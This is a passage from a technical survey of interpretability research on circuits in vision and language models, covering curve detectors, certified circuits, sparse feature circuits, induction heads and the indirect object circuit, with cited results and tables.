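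Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested single units with methods from neuroscience. Many responded to the curvature of an outline wherever it appeared, much as cells do in V4, a visual area of the brain. This is independent evidence for the feature, but it does not show whether the same weights produce it.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, using 162 models and 22,248 photographs. The researchers measured how similarly each model's second-to-last layer represented every pair of images. They reduced each model's similarities to 50 dimensions and matched these across models. The dimensions scored from almost 0 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means that a dimension recurs consistently. Repeated analyses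 of a single model typically reached 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions were well short of identical across models. People could not interpret 78 per cent of the dimensions in the least universal group, compared with 4 per cent in the most universal group.

This supports universality for only part of what the models represent, because the dimensions specific to one model contributed about as much to its similarities as the universal ones did. Mahner and colleagues also compared representations, not the connections that produce them. Researchers have largely not yet tested whether circuits, as opposed to features, recur across models.

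### Automated and certified discovery

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week studying the curve family, but it took months. Later researchers have automated the search, usually by starting from a set of example images and keeping the components that matter most for them. According to *EXP-CAM* (2025), Rajaram and colleagues used this approach to extract the parts of vision models that recognise particular concepts, and showed that editing these parts could change the model's predictions. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* removed the least important connections for each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories. The median circuit needed only 5 per cent of the connections to reach 85 per cent of the full network's score on a measure of how well a circuit can replace the full network.

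These circuits can depend heavily on the images used to find them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified Circuits* that exchanging a few images for equivalent ones can change which circuit is found, a problem that also affects circuits in language models. A circuit found from photographs of crocodiles on land may also work poorly for crocodiles in water. Their remedy can be used with any discovery algorithm.

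1. Take 50 photographs from one category and delete each with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20.
2. Run the ordinary algorithm on the remaining photographs. It scores the neurons in each layer and keeps the highest-ranked fraction.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions. Include a neuron in the certified circuit only if the counts show, with high statistical confidence, that the algorithm selects it more than 95 per cent of the time. Leave out neurons that the algorithm selects inconsistently.

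The guarantee follows from the deletions. Suppose someone replaces one photograph. In 60 per cent of the runs, the procedure would have deleted that photograph anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. It can change the outcome in at most 40 per cent of runs, and a neuron chosen in 95 per cent of them would still be chosen in at least 55 per cent. In general, if $\tau$ is the required share and $p$ the probability of deletion, the number of changes covered is

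$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, this comes to 1. Two replacements could affect 64 per cent of runs, which is too many, so the guarantee behind the main image results covers only one photograph being added, removed or exchanged. Anani and colleagues say that the certified circuit stays the same after such a change. Their proof supports the slightly weaker claim that every certified neuron keeps its majority. A neuron's share could still fall below 95 per cent, and a new run of the procedure would then leave it out.

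To test a circuit, they set all other neurons to zero and measured how often the network still named the right category. The table gives the results for the network ResNet-101 on four of their five image collections. Each result is for the circuit size that worked best, and the brackets show the share of neurons kept.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
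| Standard photographs (ImageNet) | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| Unusual settings, poses and weather (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| Blurred photographs (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |

Certified circuits were smaller and more accurate in every row. They also generally overlapped more than ordinary circuits when the researchers repeated the search on the unusual images. But the accuracy figures can mislead, because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own category. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. Removing neurons that supply evidence for other categories would raise the score in the same way, which may partly explain why a circuit can reach 94 per cent where the full network reaches 7 per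 cent.

A circuit can also be a good detector without being a good explanation of the full network. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while the neurons left out mostly responded to hands and wrists, which Anani and colleagues regard as spurious cues. But if the full network uses wrists to recognise watches, a circuit without them describes how the network should recognise a watch rather than how it does.

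*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that keeping only a circuit's features and removing everything else gave output about as poor as keeping a random circuit of the same size. Restoring the most active 3 to 4 per cent of the features outside the circuit brought the output almost back to normal, but this didn't help when a random circuit replaced the real one. The circuit was therefore important, but it also needed features that the search had left out.

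### What is still unexplained

The many small weights into the curve detectors pose a similar, smaller problem. Each may be negligible, but their combined effect could matter on cluttered photographs. A researcher could check this by deleting them from the original network and measuring the change on both photographs and drawings.

Based on the seven arguments, anything other than a curve that excites these neurons is probably rare or has a weak effect. Rare triggers are harder to rule out, because a sample of 800 images would probably miss one that appears once in a million. The neurons are also fragile, since barely visible changes in the orientation or curvature of a drawn curve moved their activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues expected that changes to individual pixels would reveal worse cases.

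It is unclear whether high-level detectors can be fully explained. Researchers can easily draw every kind of curve to test a curve detector, but testing a dog-head detector in the same way requires a three-dimensional model of a dog, and even that covers only a few of the ways dogs vary. Naming the feature also requires judgement. In the layer after mixed3b, one neuron looked like a curve detector with odd responses at two other angles until photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues argue that the main function of a family of neurons is usually clear at a glance, and that only the details take months. Automated methods are faster, but they list a circuit's components without showing what each contributes. A certified circuit for one category can still include a third of the neurons examined, and nobody has explained a circuit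 of that size weight by weight.

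## Circuits that detect features in text

Researchers could test the curve detectors one neuron at a time because each neuron had one recognisable function. Neurons in language models seldom have a single recognisable function. For example, Marks and colleagues examined a neuron in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, that is active at the beginnings and ends of sentences but more strongly on any word in a sentence that contains capital letters or numbers. They couldn't work out what it contributes. Text is also harder than a drawn curve to change in only one respect, because changing one word usually alters the grammar, topic and tone together.

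Researchers first learn a dictionary of features with a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, then trace what activates each feature. The features are easier to interpret than neurons, though many are still unclear. Machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of random neurons in Pythia-70M at an average of 33 out of 100, and that of random dictionary features at 53.

### Scoring features and edges

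The second stage requires finding the few features that matter among many thousands. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M and used existing ones for Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google. They added an error term at each place to make up for whatever the autoencoder misses, so they could treat every feature and error term as a node without changing the model's output.

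Suppose the model has to choose between "is" and "are" after "The teacher". The search works as follows, with invented numbers.

1. Run the model on "The teacher" and on its counterpart "The teachers", and store the activation of every node. The score *m* is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".
2. Estimate the effect of each node in the way that EAP-IG scores edges, from the change in its activation and the sensitivity of *m* to it. Say that a feature for singular nouns has an activation of 4 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and that raising it by 1 lowers *m* by 0.5. Its estimated effect is −0.5 × (0 − 4) = 2, a shift towards "are".
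3. Average the effects over many pairs of prompts and keep the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold.
4. Score the edges between the remaining nodes and apply a threshold to those too.

For an edge from an earlier node *u* to a later node *d*, the score is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

where the middle term counts only the direct influence of *u* on *d* and ignores routes through other nodes. If raising the singular-noun feature by 1 raises a singular-verb feature by 0.5, and raising that by 1 lowers *m* by 0.8, the edge scores −0.8 × 0.5 × (0 − 4) = 1.6. Most of the noun feature's effect of 2 therefore passes through the verb feature.

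Feature circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma recovered more than half of each model's performance at matching verbs to subjects in sentences held out from the search. Neuron circuits needed around 1,500 and 50,000 nodes to recover half. This comparison favours the feature circuits, because an error term counts as one node even though it is a whole vector, and removing the error terms in the residual stream badly damaged performance. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of this test, because early features respond to particular words that may not occur in new sentences. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the earliest part of a detector, where it first responds to the words.

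### Detecting a plural subject

To see what such a circuit contains, Marks and colleagues labelled the features used in sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees", where the next verb must agree with "girls". In both models, features at the subject detect whether it is singular or plural, and they influence the verb by two routes. In the first, they activate features that promote matching verb forms in general. In the second, features that detect the boundaries of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help carry the subject's number to the end of that clause or phrase, where the model predicts the verb.

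Gemma also has features that track whether a noun phrase is singular or plural. One is active throughout a phrase whose main noun is plural, except on any singular phrase inside it. In the example, it should be active on "girls" and "sees" but not on "the teacher". It can't just be detecting plural words, because "sees" is singular.

The circuits for relative clauses and for prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars", shared over 85 per cent of their features in each model. This suggests that the detectors respond to grammatical structure and not just to one sentence pattern. Marks and colleagues chose small circuits, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, to keep the labelling manageable. Each had a faithfulness of 0.21, which means that the labelled circuits account for only about a fifth of the models' performance.

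They also automated the search for circuits in Pythia. They grouped texts in which the model seemed to predict the next word in a similar way, then found a circuit for each group. In one group the next word was always "to", but the circuit contained two separate detectors: one for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "asked to", and one for objects that can come before it, as in "direct the user to".

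### Removing features from a classifier

If the labels on features are right, a person should be able to use them to change a model predictably. Marks and colleagues tested this with SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the features in a classifier's circuit and removes those irrelevant to its task.

Marks and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, one on the activations of Pythia and the other on those of Gemma. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The researchers traced each classifier's circuit and judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant for Pythia and 43 of 46 for Gemma. For example, they removed a feature that was active on female-related words and promoted "husband" and "née", but kept one for nursing words such as "RN". Finally, they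 tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Right about profession | Matches gender | Right about profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia, features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia, removed and retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma, original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
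| Gemma, features removed | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma, removed and retrained | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match the person's gender 50 per cent of the time. After retraining on the same biased biographies, the classifier did not go back to relying on gender, and it predicted profession as accurately as classifiers trained on balanced data. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

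For Gemma, a simpler method that compares each biography with 20 keywords, such as "nurse" and "tenure", did better than SHIFT without retraining, reaching 90.2 per cent accuracy on profession. SHIFT's advantage is that nobody has to know the unwanted signal in advance, although someone still has to recognise it among the features, which is easy for gender. Removing neurons instead of features worked much worse. Even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose the neurons with the most influence on gender predictions, removing them slightly lowered Gemma's accuracy on profession, because the same neurons helped to identify the profession.

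### The same feature in three languages

A detector for a meaning should respond to different words that share it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The attribution graph for the French version contains these steps:

1. The word "contraire" ("opposite") spans several tokens. Early features combine them and activate features for oppositeness that also respond to other languages.
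2. At "petit", early features activate others for small size. Many features there seem to respond simply to the word, but the size features had more influence on the answer.
3. At the final position, features detect that the text is French from the opening quotation mark and other clues.
4. Features for finding an antonym become active at the final position and lead to features for largeness. These combine with the French features to produce a French word for "big".

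The first three steps detect properties of the prompt. The fourth applies an operation to what they detected, so the circuit is partly algorithmic.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the size detector by replacing its features at "petit" and at the Chinese word with features for heat from an English prompt about "hot". The model answered with the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt, so its later layers must be able to use the same features in each language. The number of features the languages share is less clear. Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified graphs.

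They also compared the features active on paragraphs about many topics with those active on translations of the same paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and greater in Haiku than in a smaller model. English still has a special status, since the features for largeness promote English words more directly than words in other languages.

The graph has a gap at the fourth step. The antonym features seem to act partly by changing where attention heads attend, but the method treats attention patterns as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of counterexample to their approach.

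### Are these the model's own features?

Successful interventions show that dictionary features are useful for controlling a model, but the model itself may not use those features as its units, since another dictionary might describe the same activations equally well.

One reason for doubt is that the features depend on the size of the dictionary. One feature in a small dictionary can split into two or more in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied features for the first letters of words, using classifiers that could use only a limited number of features. For words beginning with L, a classifier did much better with two features than with one, so the dictionary had split the property between them. For N, one feature was nearly enough. Splitting was more common in dictionaries that allow fewer features to be active at once.

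Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a general feature for words beginning with L that may stay inactive on "lion" because a specific "lion" feature is active instead. Training encourages this because it favours using fewer active features. A researcher who traced only the L feature might wrongly conclude that the model hadn't detected the first letter of "lion". *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active features, so enlarging the dictionary doesn't solve the problem.

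The features a dictionary learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order and changed only these weights. They counted a feature as shared if its input and output directions both closely matched those of a single feature in the other dictionary. Only 42 per cent of features were shared in Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B. Some of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the other dictionary had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

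Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and got more favourable results. They found that 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, while about 10 per cent reappeared in almost none. Their dictionaries were smaller than the one for Llama and they compared only output directions, which probably explains part of the difference. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off.

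The unstable features also mattered less. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or next-word prediction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Most of the unstable features responded to surface details such as fragments of words. These results suggest that instability is less of a concern for large circuits that affect ordinary text, but an average over ordinary text could still hide a feature that is important on a rare topic.

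Autoencoders with more stable features can explain less of the variation in the activations. In an older type, which penalises total activity, 81 per cent of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but it explained only 83 per cent of the variation. The main type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, explained 89 per cent. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by pooling features from several dictionaries, keeping those most likely to reappear and briefly training the result. The new dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much of the variation.

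No dictionary captures all the variation in a model's activations. The autoencoders for Pythia missed between 1 and 17 per cent of it, depending on the place in the model. Even a small omission can affect predictions. When Marks and colleagues replaced the residual stream after a single layer with its reconstruction, the loss on next-word prediction rose by 0.24 to 0.58, which means that the probability given to the correct word fell, on a geometric average, to between 79 and 56 per cent of its original value. Error nodes represent the missing part in a circuit, but nobody can yet interpret what they contain.

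### Open questions

Researchers don't agree on what would show that a feature is real, but a convincing label is not enough. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and some features still received labels that predicted their activations well. Almost none of those features were stable, so checking whether a feature reappears is a useful additional test.

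But real features can fail that test too. Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same two-dimensional plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing. A feature that passes the test may also come from the way the dictionaries were trained rather than from the model. If training favours a separate feature for "lion", every dictionary may learn one. Causal tests such as SHIFT add evidence that a feature matters, but several different dictionaries might pass them.

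The weights between features are also hard to interpret. The direct weight from one feature to another depends on how closely the output direction of the first matches the input direction of the second. Under superposition the directions can't all be at right angles, so unrelated features have small weights between them by chance. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.02 in magnitude, but among a million random directions, a few will have a dot product of about 0.1 with any given direction. A researcher can't distinguish these chance weights from weak but real connections by size alone.

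Attribution graphs and sparse feature circuits reduce this interference by counting only features that are active on the chosen prompts, so they can't rule out triggers that those prompts don't contain. For the curve detectors, the weights provided evidence against a second trigger, but there is not yet an equally strong argument for text detectors.

Some properties may not correspond to single directions. For example, the orientation of a curve varies continuously, and ten neurons together cover its range. Another network could represent orientation just as well with ten detectors at different angles. Something similar may explain why some dictionary features fail to reappear. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different dictionaries occupied much the same region of activation space, though their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues treat this as evidence for one cause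 of instability and do not claim that it explains every case.

A researcher could then treat a whole region as one node and patch everything in it together. But in GPT-2 the region spanned about 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions, so patching it would change far more than one property. Researchers would first have to divide it into smaller parts, and they have no agreed way to decide where the boundaries are.

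## Circuits that copy

Copying circuits avoid some of the difficulties of text detectors because researchers can test them on random tokens that have no grammar, topic or tone. The best known is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence of the form A B … A with B. Barez and colleagues use it as a case study in three chapters of their survey.

### How the induction circuit works

In the earlier example, the circuit predicted "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", so A is "Durs" and B is "ley". The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers.

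1. The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each position to the one before it. At the first "ley", its OV part adds the identity of "Durs" to the residual stream. The stream there now contains the token itself and a record of the token before it.
2. The induction head, in the later layer, does its work at the second "Durs". Its QK part compares the current token with the record at each earlier position. The record at "ley" matches, so most of the attention goes there.
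3. The OV part of the induction head copies "ley" from that position and raises its logit.

The QK part of the induction head therefore depends on what the OV part of the previous-token head wrote. Researchers call this K-composition, because the earlier head changes the keys of the later one. For a current position *i* and an earlier position *j*, the part of the attention score that matters is

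$$x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of the current token and $x_{j-1}$ is the vector of the token just before position *j*. The matrices marked "prev" belong to the previous-token head and the other two to the induction head. If the product of all four were the identity matrix, the score would be the dot product of the two token vectors, which is high for identical tokens and near zero for most others. In a text of 100 tokens, a match that scored 9 while every other position scored 0 would receive about 99 per cent of the attention.

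*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that in small models without MLP layers, the weights of induction heads have the structure in this formula. Olsson and colleagues couldn't read the weights of larger models this way, so they defined induction heads by a test. The model receives a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit.

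Heads can pass this test with a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 of one in which an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position instead of its identity. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Both circuits perform the same operation, so the test identifies the operation but not the circuit.

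### The link with in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to make better predictions, without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower the average loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. A large drop means that the extra text helped. They proposed that induction heads might produce most of this improvement in transformers of any size, and gave six lines of evidence from 34 models.

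1. **Timing.** In models with more than one layer, induction heads form in the same short window in which in-context learning improves, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss rises from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in this window and then stays there. At 0.4, the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average.
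2. **Changes to the architecture.** A one-layer model has no earlier head to mark each token with its predecessor. When the researchers let each key include some of the key from the position before, one-layer models improved at in-context learning too, and deeper models improved earlier than usual.
3. **Ablation.** Removing the induction heads from small models without MLP layers removed almost all of their in-context learning.
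4. **Generality.** In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that pass the random-token test also do more abstract matching. One attends to the corresponding words of a translation. Another handles lines such as "purple frog: 2", where the number stands for a colour followed by an animal, and gives about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the right type.
5. **Mechanism.** The weights of small models show how the heads copy, and copying is bound to help when a text repeats itself.
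6. **Continuity.** Large models go through the same abrupt change as small ones, with similar measurements before and after.

The abrupt change is visible as a bump in the training loss. The model's mistakes also fit the explanation. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, a model became much better at completing "Dursleys" during the window but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. The timing can vary with the training set-up. For example, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction heads emerge more slowly when the context is longer.

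The evidence is weaker for large models, mainly because Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for them. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model during training, so two changes could seem simultaneous when they were not. Even exact timing would not rule out another explanation. A model may first learn to combine heads from different layers during this window, in which case many useful circuits could form at once and induction heads would be only the easiest to recognise. Larger models have more heads that could form such circuits. Olsson and colleagues therefore called their case for large models correlational.

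### Heads that carry a description of the task

Many researchers use "in-context learning" in a narrower sense, to mean doing a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", a model should answer "dry". It can't copy this answer, because the word isn't in the prompt.

In-context learning could also come from function vectors. A function vector is a compact representation of a task that researchers extract from certain attention heads. When they add it to the activations on a prompt with no useful examples, the model does the task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that carry function vectors with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled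 the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "short", and replaced the head's output on these prompts with the average. A head scored highly if this helped to restore the right answer.

The two kinds of head were mostly distinct. In seven of the models, the top 2 per cent of heads on one measure included none of the top 2 per cent on the other. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector measure. This overlap could confound an ablation study, since removing the best induction heads would also remove some heads that carry function vectors.

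Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations, leaving out any head that ranked near the top on both measures. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then harmed few-shot performance about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads still harmed it considerably. On the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, however, induction heads mattered more in most of the larger models. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from their different definitions of in-context learning.

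The two kinds of head may still be related through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs and only seem to change because their attention becomes more varied. This second explanation would not account for why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores harms performance so much.

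### Choosing which name to copy

An induction head copies the token that followed the current token's last occurrence, but many sentences require the model to choose what to copy. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied one such choice in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. It can do this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other.

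Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They took the replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". These sentences keep the grammar but remove the information about which name is repeated. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

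| Class of head | Position where it matters | Where it mainly attends | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | a record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | the position of the first "John", and a signal that the name is a repeat |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | final "to" | second "John" | a signal that reduces the name movers' attention to "John" |
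| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | the name "Mary", which raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | the reverse, which lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | "Mary", mainly when the name movers are missing |

The three name movers do the copying. To test whether they would copy other names, Wang and colleagues multiplied the vectors of many names by each head's OV matrix and converted the results into logits. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

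A name mover would copy "John" just as well if it attended to that name. The four S-inhibition heads prevent this by changing its query. Patching their contribution made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition signal includes the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect. Changing the position information from the duplicate-token and induction heads lowered the model's score almost as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the names but keeping the positions made little difference.

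The circuit uses its induction heads to locate the repeated name, although under the standard description they should copy "went", the word after the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the circuit does this. A head's behaviour on random tokens therefore does not always show what it contributes to a particular circuit.

### Backup heads and three tests

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had begun to copy "Mary", and the researchers added the eight most influential ones to the circuit as backup name movers. Four of these behave much like name movers in the intact model. The others are more varied, and one normally copies the subject of the clause. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training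 technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

Wang and colleagues applied three criteria because a faithful circuit can still omit backup heads. They replaced each head outside the circuit with its average output on sentences with three unrelated names, and scored the circuit by its average logit difference.

- **Faithfulness** requires the circuit to score about as well as the full model. The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of this, so it recovered 87 per cent.
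- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the full model to remain similar when the same heads are removed from both. A circuit fails this test if it omits a second route to "Mary" that the full model can still use.
- **Minimality** requires every head to matter. For each head, there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes the effect of this head visible.

The circuit met the minimality criterion, although some heads changed the score by only about 1 per cent of the original score. The results on completeness were mixed. The scores of the circuit and the full model stayed close when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when an algorithm chose heads one at a time to make the gap between the scores as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the full model's original score. The sets it chose mixed heads from several classes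 and were hard to interpret. The model must have ways of doing the task that the 26 heads don't capture.

Faithfulness is not enough, as a smaller circuit shows. This circuit left out the backup and negative name movers and a few other heads, and it came even closer to the full model's score, within 0.1. But it was much less complete than the 26-head circuit when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads.

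The researchers also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model uses repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent normally. Adding a sentence about John instead did not cause this problem. This is good evidence for the rule, though the researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of the test without the circuit.

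A larger gap is that the circuit contains only attention heads, so it can't explain what the MLP layers contribute. Removing a single MLP layer usually did little harm, but removing all of them except the first left the model unable to do the task.

Researchers still use this task to test new methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7 per cent of the prompts right, while Wang and colleagues found that it prefers "Mary" to "John" 99.3 per cent of the time. The figures probably differ because a model can prefer "Mary" to "John" and still rank another word above both. A circuit that accounts for the choice between two names may therefore explain little about why the model fails on a fifth of the prompts.

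### Copy suppression

The negative name movers perform copy suppression. A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier token that the model is already likely to predict again, and lowers its probability. In GPT-2 small, this lowers the probability of the right answer, "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that copy suppression reduces the penalty for overconfidence when the model is wrong.

The same operation can help in another model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that copy-suppression heads in the Pythia models mostly lower the probability of the wrong name, "John". Both names are already likely before these heads act, and the heads more strongly suppress the name that occurs more often. Whether a head helps or hurts on one task is therefore a poor description of what it does.

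### Copying circuits across training and scale

Most circuit studies examine one finished model, so their results might not apply after more training or to models of another size. Tigges and colleagues looked for the indirect object circuit in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. They used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of each model's performance.

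The components appeared at similar points in training in models of different sizes. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, consistent with the window Olsson and colleagues reported, and name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion. Individual heads did not always keep the same function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task because other heads compensated.

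Tigges and colleagues measured each step of the circuit separately to check whether the steps had changed along with the heads. For example, they ablated the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers and compared the effect with that of ablating all the name movers' inputs. The steps' shares of the effects were generally above 50 per cent and did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles. Name movers and copy-suppression heads together accounted for more than 70 per cent of the direct effect on the answer. The steps were also similar in the larger models, though the 160-million-parameter model's circuit, unlike the others, had no duplicate-token heads.

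These results support universality for the operation more than for its parts, since the heads involved can change during training while the operation stays the same. But all the models come from the Pythia family and learned from the same data in much the same way, and the task is easy enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues expect harder tasks might allow a wider range of solutions. Wang and colleagues found a hint of such variation outside the Pythia family. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, they found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the answer did not attend to either name.

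### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that mostly separate heads copy exact text and copy meaning, although some induction heads also attend to translations. They used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched a head's output at the position just before the word and measured whether "ax" became more likely one position later. Copying only "w" would not have this effect, because "w" was already in the prompt, so a head that made "ax" more likely had probably carried the whole word.

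In four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, few of the heads that copied whole words also copied single tokens. The word-copying heads attended to the end of the next word rather than to the next token. In Llama-2-7b, removing them made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Removing the token-copying heads had the opposite effect. With 32 of those removed, the model began to paraphrase, for example changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". After a similar ablation, Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

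The heads that copy tokens and the heads that copy words are not completely separate. The head that ranks third for copying tokens in Llama-2-7b also attends to the ends of words, so some heads may copy either the next token or the next word. The results were less clear in Pythia, and the two groups were harder to separate on words that are a single token. In OLMo-2-7b, some word-copying heads had copied tokens earlier in training.

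The two groups could still be applying the same operation to different content, by matching an earlier context and copying what follows. A researcher could test this by tracing what determines where the word-copying heads attend. If an earlier head stores information about what came before each word at the end of that word, the circuit would have the same two-part structure as the one for "Durs" and "ley".

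### How much in-context learning is copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether a model needs copying to develop its other abilities. Ablating a finished model can't reveal this, so they reduced the incentive to copy during training. They trained a billion-parameter model in the ordinary way and another with certain tokens left out of the loss. They left out a token if it and the token before it had already occurred as a pair earlier in the text. These tokens made up 31.7 per cent of the data.

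After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model correctly continued repeated random sequences 93.7 per cent of the time and the altered model 13.3 per cent. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5 per cent, so the effect depended on which tokens the researchers left out. The altered model never went through the abrupt change. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80 per cent on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

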